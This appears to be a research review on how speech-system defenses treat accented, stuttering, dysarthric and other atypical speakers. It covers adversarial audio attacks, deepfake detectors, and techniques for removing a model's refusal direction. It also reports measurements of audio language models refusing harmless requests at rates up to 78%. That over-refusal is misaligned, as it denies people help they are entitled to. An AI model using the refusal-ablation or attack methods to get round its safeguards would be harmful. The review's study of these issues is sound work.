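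The integrated measure makes the two filters harder to compare than they look in the table. If the smoothing filter rejects a recording whenever its p-value is above $\alpha$, adding up rejections over all values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives the p-value. A group's score for smoothing is therefore close to its average p-value. For neural rejection, which rejects recordings whose confidence is below the threshold, the score is close to one minus the group's average confidence. The same threshold of 0.5 is extremely lenient for smoothing and fairly strict for neural rejection. A fairer comparison would set both filters to stop the same share of attacks and then count false rejections.

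Relative to how much each filter rejected, smoothing was less equal across accents than neural rejection. Its accent gap was about 1.5 times its overall score with ten copies and roughly three times with 10,000, though rounding makes the last figure very uncertain. For neural rejection, the gap was 0.8 times the overall score. The absolute gap matters more to a speaker, and a filter that wrongly rejects about one recording in a thousand inconveniences hardly anyone. But smoothing's absolute gap was small because it rejected less overall, which is little evidence that it treats accents evenly.

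The study also did not measure whether the filters still caught attacks, which the researchers leave to future work. A vote among 10,000 copies would probably accept most attacked recordings too, since an attack that wins a clear majority for the wrong word passes the test as easily as genuine speech. Smoothing would then have to protect people through the noise itself rather than by rejecting recordings. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could also force the filter to reject a recording by altering it so that two answers nearly tie.

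The comparison also omits wrong answers. When most noisy copies lead to the same mistake, the filter accepts it, and the measure counts no false rejection. For the warehouse worker commanding a robot, an accepted mistake would be worse than having to repeat the command. Of the two models, only the smoothed one was trained on noisy speech, so part of the difference between the filters may come from training.

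Results from image recognition suggest that smoothing can leave accuracy quite uneven. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the gaps in accuracy between image classes grew as the noise increased. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that a smoothed classifier made many errors on cats and dogs but few on cars and ships, much as adversarially trained classifiers did. These studies compared kinds of object rather than groups of people, but some speakers could similarly get less accurate results if their words are harder for the model to tell apart.

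Researchers are working on the problem for images. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives a limit on a smoothed classifier's error on its worst class and presents a training method that improves performance on that class. A developer could perhaps adapt the method to speaker groups, but would need recordings labeled by group.

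### Are accented speakers easier targets?

Accented speakers seem to be easier targets, at least with one older recognizer. *ACES* (Parekh, 2026) attacked wav2vec 2.0 by altering 100 Common Voice recordings from each of seven accents. The alterations were about 60 dB quieter than the speech, or about a millionth of its power. The model had no defense, so the test concerns who needs protection, not what harm a defense might do.

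Parekh also wanted to know whether accent itself is a weak point. He trained a simple classifier to recognize accents from the activity in the recognizer's third layer, and took the eight directions in that activity that best distinguished them. A special attack then aimed to cause transcription errors and to push the activity along those directions at the same time. It searched for the alteration $\delta$ that maximized

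$$L(x+\delta) + \beta\,\left\lVert \Pi_U\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the transcription loss, $h$ is the layer's activity, $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of a change that lies along the accent directions, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that part. The ordinary attack used only $L$. The table gives WER in percent.

| Accent | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack along accent directions |
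|---|---|---|---|
| American | 19.4 | 28.4 | 24.5 |
| African | 27.1 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| Bermudian | 30.9 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| Singaporean | 31.9 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| Welsh | 39.4 | 52.9 | 46.8 |
| Malaysian | 39.8 | 58.1 | 52.6 |
| Indian | 40.7 | 56.7 | 56.3 |

The ordinary attack raised the error rate by 9 percentage points for American accents and by 11 to 18 points for the others. In relative terms, American speakers did no better than most. Their error rate rose by 46%, compared with 34% to 50% for the other accents. But the number of added errors matters more to someone using the recognizer than the percentage increase.

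The attack along accent directions widened the gap between the best and worst accents from 21.3 to 31.8 points, compared with 29.7 under the ordinary attack. But it did so by sparing American speakers. It caused fewer errors than the ordinary attack for every accent, so an attacker who only wanted to cause errors would have no reason to prefer it.

The special role of accent is also less certain than the general pattern. A control attack along random directions produced a gap of 30.9 points, 0.9 less than the attack along accent directions. The accent directions caused more errors than random ones for six of the seven accents, by an average of 1.3 points across all seven. When Parekh derived the directions from shuffled accent labels, these extra errors disappeared. With an attack five times as large, the difference between the two gaps grew from 0.9 to 4.8 points.

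Attacking recordings one at a time instead of in batches made a bigger difference, however. It lowered the WER for Indian accents from 56.3% to 49.0% in the attack along accent directions. Parekh also didn't control for recording conditions, so some accent groups may have had worse microphones.

Parekh tried halving the activity along accent directions, which may be a weak point. Without an attack, the average WER rose slightly, from 32.7% to 33.0%, with a rise of 0.7 points for Welsh accents and a fall of 0.1 for American ones. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they show no sign of a benefit. He suggests that the features that distinguish accents also help to distinguish speech sounds, so a defense that removes accent information may also remove some information about the words.

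Evidence on other groups is mixed. Shah and colleagues attacked undefended recognizers with alterations tailored to each recording. On average, the attacks raised Whisper large's WER by 54 points for English and 65 for Spanish. The gap between the languages was wider for Whisper base, whose WER rose by 89 and 160 points. In English audiobooks, the attacks raised Whisper large's error rate more for women than for men, which surprised the researchers because the attacks don't target any particular range of pitch.

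*A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) found only minor differences between women and men, or between German, Italian and English. The models it tested recognized emotions, not words, and the recordings came from six to 24 actors per language, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

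Across the recognizers that Shah and colleagues tested, accuracy on clean speech was only weakly related to resistance to attack. The large wav2vec 2.0 model had a higher word error rate on clean English than NVIDIA's Canary (9.7% versus 6.0%), but the tailored attacks raised its rate by only 31 points, compared with 62 for Canary. This comparison is between models, however. Within a single model, the groups with more errors may still be easier targets, as they were in Parekh's test.

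The attacks by Parekh and by Shah and colleagues aimed to cause any error. An attacker who wants a warehouse robot to move has to make the recognizer output a particular command, which is harder. Neither study tested whether forcing a particular command is easier when the speaker has an accent.

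## Do detectors and confidence thresholds reject atypical speakers more often?

Detectors and confidence thresholds can reject atypical speakers much more often than others, but few published figures separate the effects of the speaker and the recording. The most striking result, on stuttering, comes mostly from a change of recordings. The evidence is somewhat better for South Asian accents. People who pause or speak quietly may also lose words before recognition starts.

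### A small difference in scores

A threshold filter gives each recording a score, such as how suspicious it sounds or how unsure the recognizer is, and rejects it if the score is above a cut-off. If a group's scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a cut-off $t$ rejects this share of them:

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu}{s}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

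Suppose typical speakers' scores have a mean of 0 and atypical speakers' scores have a mean of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen atypical speaker would score higher than a randomly chosen typical speaker only 64% of the time. The table shows how many genuine recordings from each group the filter rejects as the developer tightens the cut-off.

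| Cut-off $t$ | Typical speakers rejected | Atypical speakers rejected | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.84 | 20% | 36.6% | 1.8 | 16.6 |

As with word error rates, the ratio alone is misleading. A stricter filter could look fairer because the ratio shrinks even as the gap in percentage points grows. Stricter filters are appealing because they stop more attacks. If attacked recordings have a mean score of 3 and the same spread, moving from the 1% cut-off to the 5% one raises the share of attacks caught from 75% to 91%. It also rejects 4 more of every 100 recordings from typical speakers and 9 more of every 100 from atypical speakers.

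Detectors could also reject atypical speakers more often even if their average score matched that of typical speakers. If atypical speakers' scores had a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 1.5, the 1% cut-off would reject 6% of their recordings. This could matter for dysarthria, since speech varies so much between mild and severe cases.

### Abstaining when unsure

A model can also abstain when its confidence is low, which researchers call selective classification. It answers fewer questions but should get a larger share of them right. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. None contained speech, but the method works the same way for any classifier.

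Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the groups with the lowest accuracy benefited much less. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of the examples it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a task of identifying hair color in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

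Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random. The worst-performing group would have done better with the hypothetical model, so abstaining did more than preserve an existing gap.

They explain the result with the margin $m$, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when its answer is wrong. A model that abstains below a confidence of $\tau$ gives only the answers with $m \ge \tau$, which are right, and those with $m \le -\tau$, which are wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is therefore

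$$\frac{\Pr(m \ge \tau)}{\Pr(m \ge \tau) + \Pr(m \le -\tau)}$$

When a group's margins form a bell curve, a stricter threshold always raises the model's accuracy for that group if the model is right more than half the time without abstaining. It always lowers accuracy if the model is right less than half the time, because most of its confident answers are then wrong. The proof covers any symmetric distribution whose lower tail thins out steadily enough, a property called left-log-concavity.

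The table works this out for three imaginary groups whose margins have a standard deviation of 1, with a threshold of 1.

| Mean margin | Accuracy without abstaining | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The second group's accuracy improves but falls further behind the first group's, and the model answers the second group less often. The model also answers the third group less often, and a larger share of its answers to that group are wrong.

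Alsayegh and Masood measured word error rates above 51% for commercial recognizers on severely dysarthric speech. At that error rate, discarding low-confidence words could leave a transcript with an even larger share of wrong ones, depending on how confident the recognizer is in its mistakes, which can differ from group to group. The datasets that Jones and colleagues chose contain misleading clues, such as a chest tube that usually accompanies the disease, and these make a model confident in wrong answers. A speech recognizer may instead have low confidence on an unfamiliar accent, and the speaker would then get more rejections but fewer accepted mistakes.

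In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine models that help people decide on loans or estimate the risk of reoffending. A model's stated probabilities can be right on average for the whole population but wrong for a small group, so a single confidence threshold can withhold predictions about that group more often. Instead of withholding uncertain predictions, they prefer to show them with a warning, partly because they think this is easier to defend under British equality law. They leave open whether such warnings improve decisions.

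A dictation program could do something similar by underlining doubtful words instead of leaving them out. A warning from a warehouse robot would help only if the robot waited for someone to confirm the command.

### Stuttering and synthetic-speech detectors

Some filters look for synthetic speech, because an attacker can imitate someone with a cloned voice. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) warns that all such detectors label some genuine speech as fake. Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors in *FairSSD* to find out whose genuine speech they mislabel.

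The study's main measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes. The six detectors had a mean equal error rate of 5.29% on ASVspoof 2019, the benchmark used to train and test them. The mean rose to 36.31% when the researchers kept the benchmark's fakes but replaced its genuine speech with 21,855 clips from SEP-28k, a collection of podcasts with people who stutter. They conclude that the detectors are unfair to people who stutter.

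Their appendix suggests a different explanation. It gives equal error rates for the same fakes combined with genuine speech from Common Voice. The last two columns of this table show those rates for people in their twenties with American accents. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Benchmark | Stuttered podcasts | Common Voice, men | Common Voice, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSSDNet | 1.6 | 34.1 | 46.6 | 45.1 |
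| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 0.2 | 18.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Spec-ResNet | 10.1 | 47.2 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| PS3DT | 4.5 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 23.0 |
| LFCC-GMMs | 3.7 | 49.1 | 68.6 | 66.6 |
| MFCC-ResNet | 11.6 | 46.9 | 43.5 | 42.1 |
| Mean | 5.3 | 36.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |

On average, the detectors did worse on these Common Voice speakers than on the stuttered podcasts. Most of the rise from 5.29% therefore seems to come from testing on recordings from outside the benchmark. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Dar and Ross, 2026) notes that a detector with an error rate below 1% on one dataset can have one twenty times higher on another. Several rates in the table are above 50%, which is worse than guessing, so those detectors tended to rate genuine Common Voice recordings as more suspicious than the fakes.

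The exception is Wav2Vec2-AASIST, the most accurate detector on the benchmark. Its equal error rate was over four times as high on the stuttered podcasts as on Common Voice. The result is still worrying because developers would be most likely to choose this detector.

Even this comparison mixes stuttering with other differences. Podcasts are mostly conversation, while Common Voice is read speech. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, found that detectors have the most trouble with conversational recordings, such as interviews and online meetings. Podcast producers may also have processed the audio, as *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) points out about SEP-28k.

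Processing alone can greatly change how often a detector flags genuine speech as fake. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026), a study of political deepfakes in Brazil, the detector DF-Arena-1B wrongly flagged 18.7% of genuine recordings after conversion to MP3 and 94.8% after conversion to OGG, another compressed format.

Yadav and colleagues removed podcast clips with poor sound, background music, or only silence or noise. This made the recordings more comparable, but it may have removed some silent blocks in stuttered speech. A better test would compare stuttered and fluent passages by the same person in the same episode.

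### Accents and age

The accent results are easier to interpret because all the genuine speech comes from Common Voice. Yadav and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the benchmark, then counted false rejections at that threshold. The table gives the results, in percent, for Wav2Vec2-AASIST on women in their twenties.

| Threshold on the benchmark | Canadian | American | British | Australian | South Asian |
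|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 8% of fakes | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 27.5 |
| Equal error rate | 21.5 | 29.3 | 33.9 | 61.5 | 73.8 |
| Rejects 8% of genuine speech | 89.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

From the first threshold to the second, the ratio between the rejection rates of South Asian and American women falls from about 12 to 2.5, while the gap grows from 25 to 44 percentage points. The illustration with normally distributed scores shows the same pattern. At the third threshold, the gap is small only because the detector rejects nearly everyone.

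South Asian men also had a higher false rejection rate than American men at the second threshold (55% versus 27%). PS3DT rejected South Asian speakers more often than American ones too, by 15 percentage points for women and 3 for men. The other four detectors rejected over 80% of every accent group at the second threshold, so their results are little help in comparing accents.

Accent is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At the second threshold, Wav2Vec2-AASIST rejected 61.5% of recordings from Australian women but 21.8% from Australian men, the lowest rate of any male group. The researchers counted recordings rather than speakers, so a few volunteers who contributed many recordings on unusual microphones could have a large effect on a group's rate. The researchers drew each sample five times and got nearly the same result, but redrawing from the same pool of recordings can't rule out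 such an effect.

Dar and Ross suggest how detectors could disadvantage unfamiliar speakers. In standard training data, a speaker's identity partly predicts whether a recording is fake, so detectors learn something about who is talking as well as how the sound was made. On their measure of dependence on speaker identity, misclassified recordings scored 29 to 52 times higher than correctly classified ones. The measure doesn't show whether the effect is worse for some accents than for others.

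The closest evidence on children comes from teenagers. At the first threshold, Wav2Vec2-AASIST rejected 12.8% of recordings from teenage girls with American accents and at most 2.7% from women in any older age group. The rate for boys was 4.1%, about the same as for men in their forties.

For older people, the problem may be weaker protection against fakes. *SCDF* (2025) found that detectors missed more fakes of older voices and had the most trouble with speakers over 70. Tests that use only fakes can't measure how often detectors reject genuine speakers. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026), for example, covers 66 languages but includes no genuine speech in those languages.

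### A detector with no apparent bias

Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025), researchers at Intel, found no sign of bias in a newer detector. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, they tested it on Fair-Speech, the collection of American English speech that Ginjala and colleagues used to audit speech recognizers. The detector correctly accepted recordings across all categories of age, gender, ethnicity, region and first language. The few it rejected had much poorer sound quality.

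This is good evidence that large gaps between such groups aren't inevitable. But the paper gives no error rates by group, and its categories don't include stuttering or dysarthria, so the result can't be extended to them. Fair-Speech recordings may also be easy for a detector. On another collection, which the researchers treated as entirely genuine, the version of their detector with the lowest average error wrongly flagged 7.6% of recordings.

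Errors caused by poor sound quality can still do harm. Lopez and colleagues found that detectors generally made more errors on short or noisy recordings. People in noisy places would therefore face more rejections, as might anyone with a cheap microphone or a bad connection. On a later benchmark, ASVspoof 5, their earlier models also did poorly on compressed genuine speech, although one detected the fakes almost perfectly.

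Training a detector on recordings with added noise, echoes and other distortions cut its equal error rate on that benchmark from 7.68% to 3.57%. The older detectors in FairSSD may have failed partly because their training recordings were too clean and too similar.

### The focus on gender

Fairness research on detectors in 2026 has mostly concerned gender, which benchmarks usually record. In *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) tested five detectors on ASVspoof 5, which has nearly equal numbers of women and men. The AASIST detector wrongly rejected 35.8% of men's recordings and 27.9% of women's. Another detector, using a pitch-based representation of sound, wrongly rejected 27.1% of men's and 35.7% of women's.

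*Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that two models had false rejection rates 5 to 6 points higher for women, despite balanced training data. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) examines how gender bias depends on the training data. Balanced data doesn't guarantee equal false rejection rates, but these studies can't show what happens to speakers who are rare in the training data.

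### Dysarthria and synthetic voices

Detectors trained on healthy speech seem unreliable on dysarthric speech, but it is unclear whether they reject it too often. In *HCFD*, Akhtar, Girish and Singh (2026) made fakes by passing recordings of people with dysarthria, Alzheimer's disease or depression through seven neural codecs. The AASIST detector, which they trained on healthy speech, classified only 36.7% of the English dysarthric recordings correctly.

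That figure combines rejected genuine speech with missed fakes. The dataset has seven fakes for every genuine recording. If the test had the same proportions, the detector must have missed more than half the fakes, even if it rejected every genuine recording. Missed fakes would then account for most of its errors, so the figure would mainly reflect poor protection for these speakers rather than frequent rejection.

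A new detector that Akhtar and colleagues trained on dysarthric speech can tell genuine recordings from fakes with an equal error rate of 6.2%. At that threshold, it would reject about one genuine recording in 16. The test speakers weren't in the training data, but the codecs used to make the test fakes were. The English recordings come from TORGO, which has only eight dysarthric speakers.

A more accurate detector could make things worse for people who have lost their natural voice and speak with a synthetic one. King notes that the term "voice cloning" probably comes from work to give synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease, of which ALS is the most common form. A perfect detector would reject all speech from such a voice because it is synthetic, even though the person using it isn't an attacker. Retraining the detector on more varied speakers wouldn't solve this, because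 the system needs another way to check that the person is entitled to use the voice.

### Words lost before recognition

Many ordinary recognizers also use thresholds to decide what counts as speech. A voice-activity detector labels short slices of audio as speech or silence. The system may discard the silence, and it can also use the labels to decide when someone has finished talking. Suppose an assistant stops listening after 0.8 seconds of silence. If someone who stutters says "call" and then blocks silently for a second on "Maria", the recognizer receives only "call".

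*Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* explains that a voice-activity detector can label a silent block as non-speech because the block contains little or no sound. Discarding only the block removes no words from the recognizer's input, but treating it as the end of the request loses everything said afterward.

*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) reports a survey of people who stutter, in which 36 of 59 respondents said that voice assistants cut them off before they had finished speaking. Slightly fewer, 34, said that assistants didn't understand their speech well enough. The timing threshold that cuts speakers off appears to be at least as common a problem for this group as recognition, but the survey didn't include fluent speakers for comparison.

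Voice-activity detectors can also miss speech that contains no long pauses. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024) reports a test of two off-the-shelf detectors for removing recordings without speech from a collection of disordered English speech. The test used 32,000 recordings from 20 speakers whose conditions seemed most likely to cause problems. Afterward, the researchers decided not to use voice-activity detection anywhere in preparing the data. They say a more permissive threshold might help, but a detector trained on impaired speech would very likely be better.

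A permissive threshold is harder to use in noisy places. The same paper cites a test in which noise reduced a detector's precision on typical speech from 90% to 80%, so more of what it labeled as speech was not speech. A developer could raise the threshold to keep the noise out, but would probably also lose quiet speech and weak consonants.

These losses are easy to overlook because the system doesn't report when it rejects speech. They count as deleted words in the word error rate, but only if researchers test the whole system. If someone has already trimmed the recordings, the word error rate may leave out the missing words.

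Filtering training data can also affect later systems. Lopez and colleagues filtered part of their training data by using voice-activity detection to drop recordings with less than four seconds of speech. Such filtering could remove more recordings from people who pause a lot or speak softly, leaving the new system with even fewer examples of their speech.

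## Do safety refusals in voice assistants depend on the speaker?

Some models' refusals change with the speaker's voice, but the direction differs between models, and the tests used synthetic voices. No published study seems to compare how often assistants refuse everyday requests from typical speakers and from real accented, dysarthric or child speakers. Refusals averaged across speakers are better documented, and a stricter setting can nearly triple the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

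### How refusals arise

Large audio language models learn to refuse mainly through safety training, where developers fine-tune them on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of text models, explains how this leads to over-refusal. The model learns to refuse when it detects any cue common in the harmful examples, even if the cue itself is harmless. If many of those examples begin with "how do I get rid of", the model may also refuse to help someone get rid of ants.

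Developers can add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks each request and blocks any that seem harmful. Some guards analyze the audio, others a transcript. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes running a text classifier on transcripts of what users said and blocking the output if it found erotic or violent language. Developers can also use a cautionary system prompt, a written instruction the model receives with every request, which takes fewer resources than a guard model.

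Steering changes the model's internal activity while it runs. AEGIS, a defense that Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built for audio language models, has a small network in the middle layers that gives each request a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, AEGIS changes the activity $h_\ell$ in each of several later layers:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, g\, B_\ell(A_\ell(h_\ell))$$

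Here $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are small matrices trained to produce refusals, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If a certain kind of voice raised $g$ on harmless requests, people with that voice would get more refusals.

### Misheard words and the sound of a voice

A speaker's voice could affect whether an assistant refuses a request if the assistant mishears the words. For example, it may refuse to answer "How do I make a bun?" if it mistakes "bun" for "gun". Even if it hears every word correctly, it could still refuse because of how the speaker sounds, for example if it treats an angry tone as a sign of bad intent.

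If mishearing a harmless request makes a system more likely to refuse it, speakers whom the system mishears more often would get more refusals. Suppose a system refuses 2% of harmless requests that it hears correctly and 5% of those in which it gets at least one word wrong. If word errors are independent, a six-word request has a 26% chance of containing an error for a speaker with a 5% word error rate, and a 74% chance for a speaker with a 20% rate. The system would then refuse 2.8% of the first speaker's harmless requests and 4.2% of the second's. The 5% refusal rate for misheard requests is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

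Refusals can depend on the speaker even when the transcript is perfect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2019 research in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. A guard that reads transcripts could make the same mistake with speakers of that dialect.

*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) found that every audio model it tested made more female associations when the voice was higher-pitched. The finding concerns stereotypes rather than refusals, but it shows that pitch can affect what a model writes.

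Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, provide indirect evidence on which cause matters more. They measured how strongly a model leans toward refusing from the first word of its answer. Let $R$ be a list of openings typical of refusals, such as "Sorry", and $C$ a list typical of compliance, such as "Sure". If the model gives each opening $t$ a score $z_t$, its refusal margin is

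$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

For each layer they tested, they found the direction $r$ that best separated the model's average activity on harmful requests from that on harmless ones. They then removed the part of the activity $h$ along that direction, leaving

$$h_\perp = h - (h^\top r)\, r$$

and rescaled the result to its original size. If the margin fell, refusal depended on that direction.

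In Qwen2.5-Omni, doing this at layer 16 of the language model's 28 layers lowered the average margin on harmful requests from 6.85 to −0.25. The odds of the reply opening with a refusal fell from about 940 to 1 to slightly less than even. Doing the same where audio features enter the language model changed the margin by only 0.013. The four other models showed the same pattern, with the largest effects inside the language model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction computed from typed requests worked almost as well on spoken requests as one computed from speech, but on typed requests the speech direction had only 73% of the effect of the typed direction.

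Typed and spoken requests share much, but not all, of the refusal signal, so the words a model recognizes, correctly or not, probably matter more than how they sound. This is an inference, because Foo and Lee compared harmful requests with harmless ones but did not compare speakers. An unusual voice could still shift the language model's activity along the refusal direction. Switching off the audio encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7, so the audio clearly matters, and the researchers tested only some directions at the point where the audio enters the model.

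The size of the effect is also uncertain. Only the harmless requests followed templates, so the direction partly reflects phrasing. With more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, but it was still far larger than at an early layer.

### The cost of stricter settings

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, measured how often ten open models refused harmless requests. They had a speech synthesizer read 100 such requests and gave the models only the audio. With no added defense, the models refused 17.1% of them on average. VoiceShield, a guard based on Whisper, raised the rate to 30.7%, and a defensive system prompt raised it to 46.1%.

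The guard therefore blocked about one in six of the harmless requests that the models would otherwise have answered. The prompt had an even broader effect, leaving at most two of the 100 harmless requests answered by all ten models. Everyday requests would probably be refused less often, because the test requests came from a safety benchmark whose harmless requests cover the same topics as its harmful ones.

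AEGIS causes fewer needless refusals on average. Liao and colleagues tested it on a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Without a defense, the six models refused between 3.2% and 36.8% of these requests. AEGIS raised the rate by an average of 6.3 percentage points. They call this marginal, but the increase ranged from 0.5 points for VITA-1.5 to 10.4 for Gemma 4 E4B, whose rate nearly doubled. Voxtral Small's rate more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%.

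They also compared defenses on one model, Qwen2-Audio, which already refused 36.8% of the harmless requests. AEGIS did slightly better than in the main test because this comparison used a version trained on fewer kinds of harmful audio.

| Defense | Method | Points added | Resulting refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSteer | Further safety training | 0.8 | 37.6% |
| Whisper | Transcribes the request first | 1.4 | 38.2% |
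| AEGIS | Steers only risky requests | 5.3 | 42.1% |
| RRS | Further safety training | 11.3 | 48.1% |
| ALMGuard | Alters the audio to trigger caution | 12.0 | 48.8% |
| Defensive prompt | Written instruction | 12.0 | 48.8% |
| SARSteer | Steers toward refusal | 41.6 | 78.4% |

Steering can evidently be among the least or the most disruptive options for harmless requests. The difference seems to depend on how well the defense picks out risky requests. When Liao and colleagues removed the risk score from AEGIS, so that it intervened on every request, it added 21.9 points instead of 5.3. The risk score spares most harmless requests, but it also determines whose harmless requests are still affected, and nobody has checked whether it works equally well for all voices.

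Transcribing first seems to have little downside in this test because a synthesizer read the requests clearly. A severely dysarthric speaker's transcript might contain more wrong words than right ones, and the model would have only that transcript to judge. The tests of AEGIS and VoiceShield don't compare speakers, so they can't show whether the added refusals affect some speakers more than others.

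### When the background makes a request harmless

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that sound harmful unless the listener notices the background sound. Asking how to smash a car window might suggest theft, but not if sirens are wailing and someone is shouting from inside the car. The researchers took background sound from 50 AI-generated videos of scenes such as farms, kitchens and emergencies, and mixed each with ten synthesized requests, for 500 in all. People who checked a sample judged 95% of the requests harmless with the background sound and 92% harmful without it.

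The 12 models refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of the requests. A safety prompt generally raised these rates, in some cases to 100%. Giving the models a written description of the background lowered each model's average rate, which means they had made too little use of the audio.

This suggests that an assistant may not recognize when a speaker's noisy surroundings explain an odd request. A defense that removes background sound could make this worse. If a purifier or denoiser strips out the sirens, the model receives only a question about smashing a window.

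The results don't suggest that noise itself causes refusals. The researchers also gave the models the same 500 requests without background sound, when refusing is usually right. They published a combined score $M$, the harmonic mean of the share refused without the background, $T$, and the share answered with it, $1-O$. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{M(1-O)}{2(1-O) - M}$$

By this calculation, 11 of the 12 models refused the requests less often with the background than without it. Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate fell from about 83% to 18%. GPT-Audio was the exception, refusing about 42% without the background and 43% with it. Refusals by the other models may have fallen partly because the background sound covered the words, not because the models recognized the scene.

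Ordinary traffic or machinery noise doesn't make a request seem more innocent, so it might not lower refusals in the same way. The benchmark also can't show how often noise makes a model mishear a harmless request as a harmful one, because all the requests sounded harmful to begin with and the synthesized speech was easy to recognize before mixing (Whisper's word error rate was 2.6%).

### Gender, speed and emotion

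Yang and colleagues also varied the synthetic voice while keeping the words and background the same. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female voice, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% and 41.7%. The speech was clear enough that mishearing is unlikely to explain the difference, so the sound of the voice probably had some effect on whether these two models refused.

Gender itself may not explain that effect. Synthetic voices differ in more than pitch, and a background sound can mask one voice more than another. Chance may also have contributed, because the 500 requests share only 50 background sounds and the researchers compared many models and voice features.

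The researchers saw no clear pattern across models for other changes. Faster speech led to more refusals from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and fewer from MiMo-V2-Omni. Gemini refused a happy voice slightly more often than a neutral one (68.5% versus 65.8%), while Qwen3-Omni refused it less often (44.5% versus 49.8%). Someone who speaks slowly because of dysarthria might get more refusals from one assistant and fewer from another, but slowed synthetic speech doesn't reproduce the disorder's other effects on speech.

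### Accents

Audio language models seem to handle synthetic accents well, but the main evidence is about whether they answer correctly, not whether they refuse. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked nine models multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean, with two or three accents per language. The models were much less sensitive to accent and gender than to the language or the order of the options. With the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80 to 82% of questions correctly in American, British and Indian English, and 62 to 67% in Chinese and Korean.

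OpenAI tested refusals directly in GPT-4o, an older model trained on a range of voices to make its behavior consistent. The company synthesized test conversations from samples of 27 English voices from many countries and found no difference across voices in how the model followed its safety rules. It acknowledged that such tests may miss the effects of intonation, background noise or several people talking at once.

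But synthetic accents may be too easy to understand. For 91% of the English clips that Wei and colleagues made, at least one of two speech recognizers produced a perfect transcript. With real recordings, Whisper's word error rate was about five times as high for Indian accents as for Canadian ones. Tests with clear synthetic speech therefore mostly rule out mishearing, which is probably the more likely cause of unequal refusals.

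Synthetic voices may be good enough for some tests. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which tested whether audio models give in to a user's mistaken opinions, had three people record 100 of its math questions. The recordings gave results close to those for synthetic speech. But three speakers can't represent the range of accents, let alone speech disorders, and the researchers call for a broader test.

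### Dysarthric speech

Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, report refusals with real dysarthric speakers. They asked ten models to transcribe about 11,000 recordings of American adults with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. They then repeated the test with clinical details in the prompt, such as the speaker's diagnosis and how clearly they pronounced consonants, to see whether this helped.

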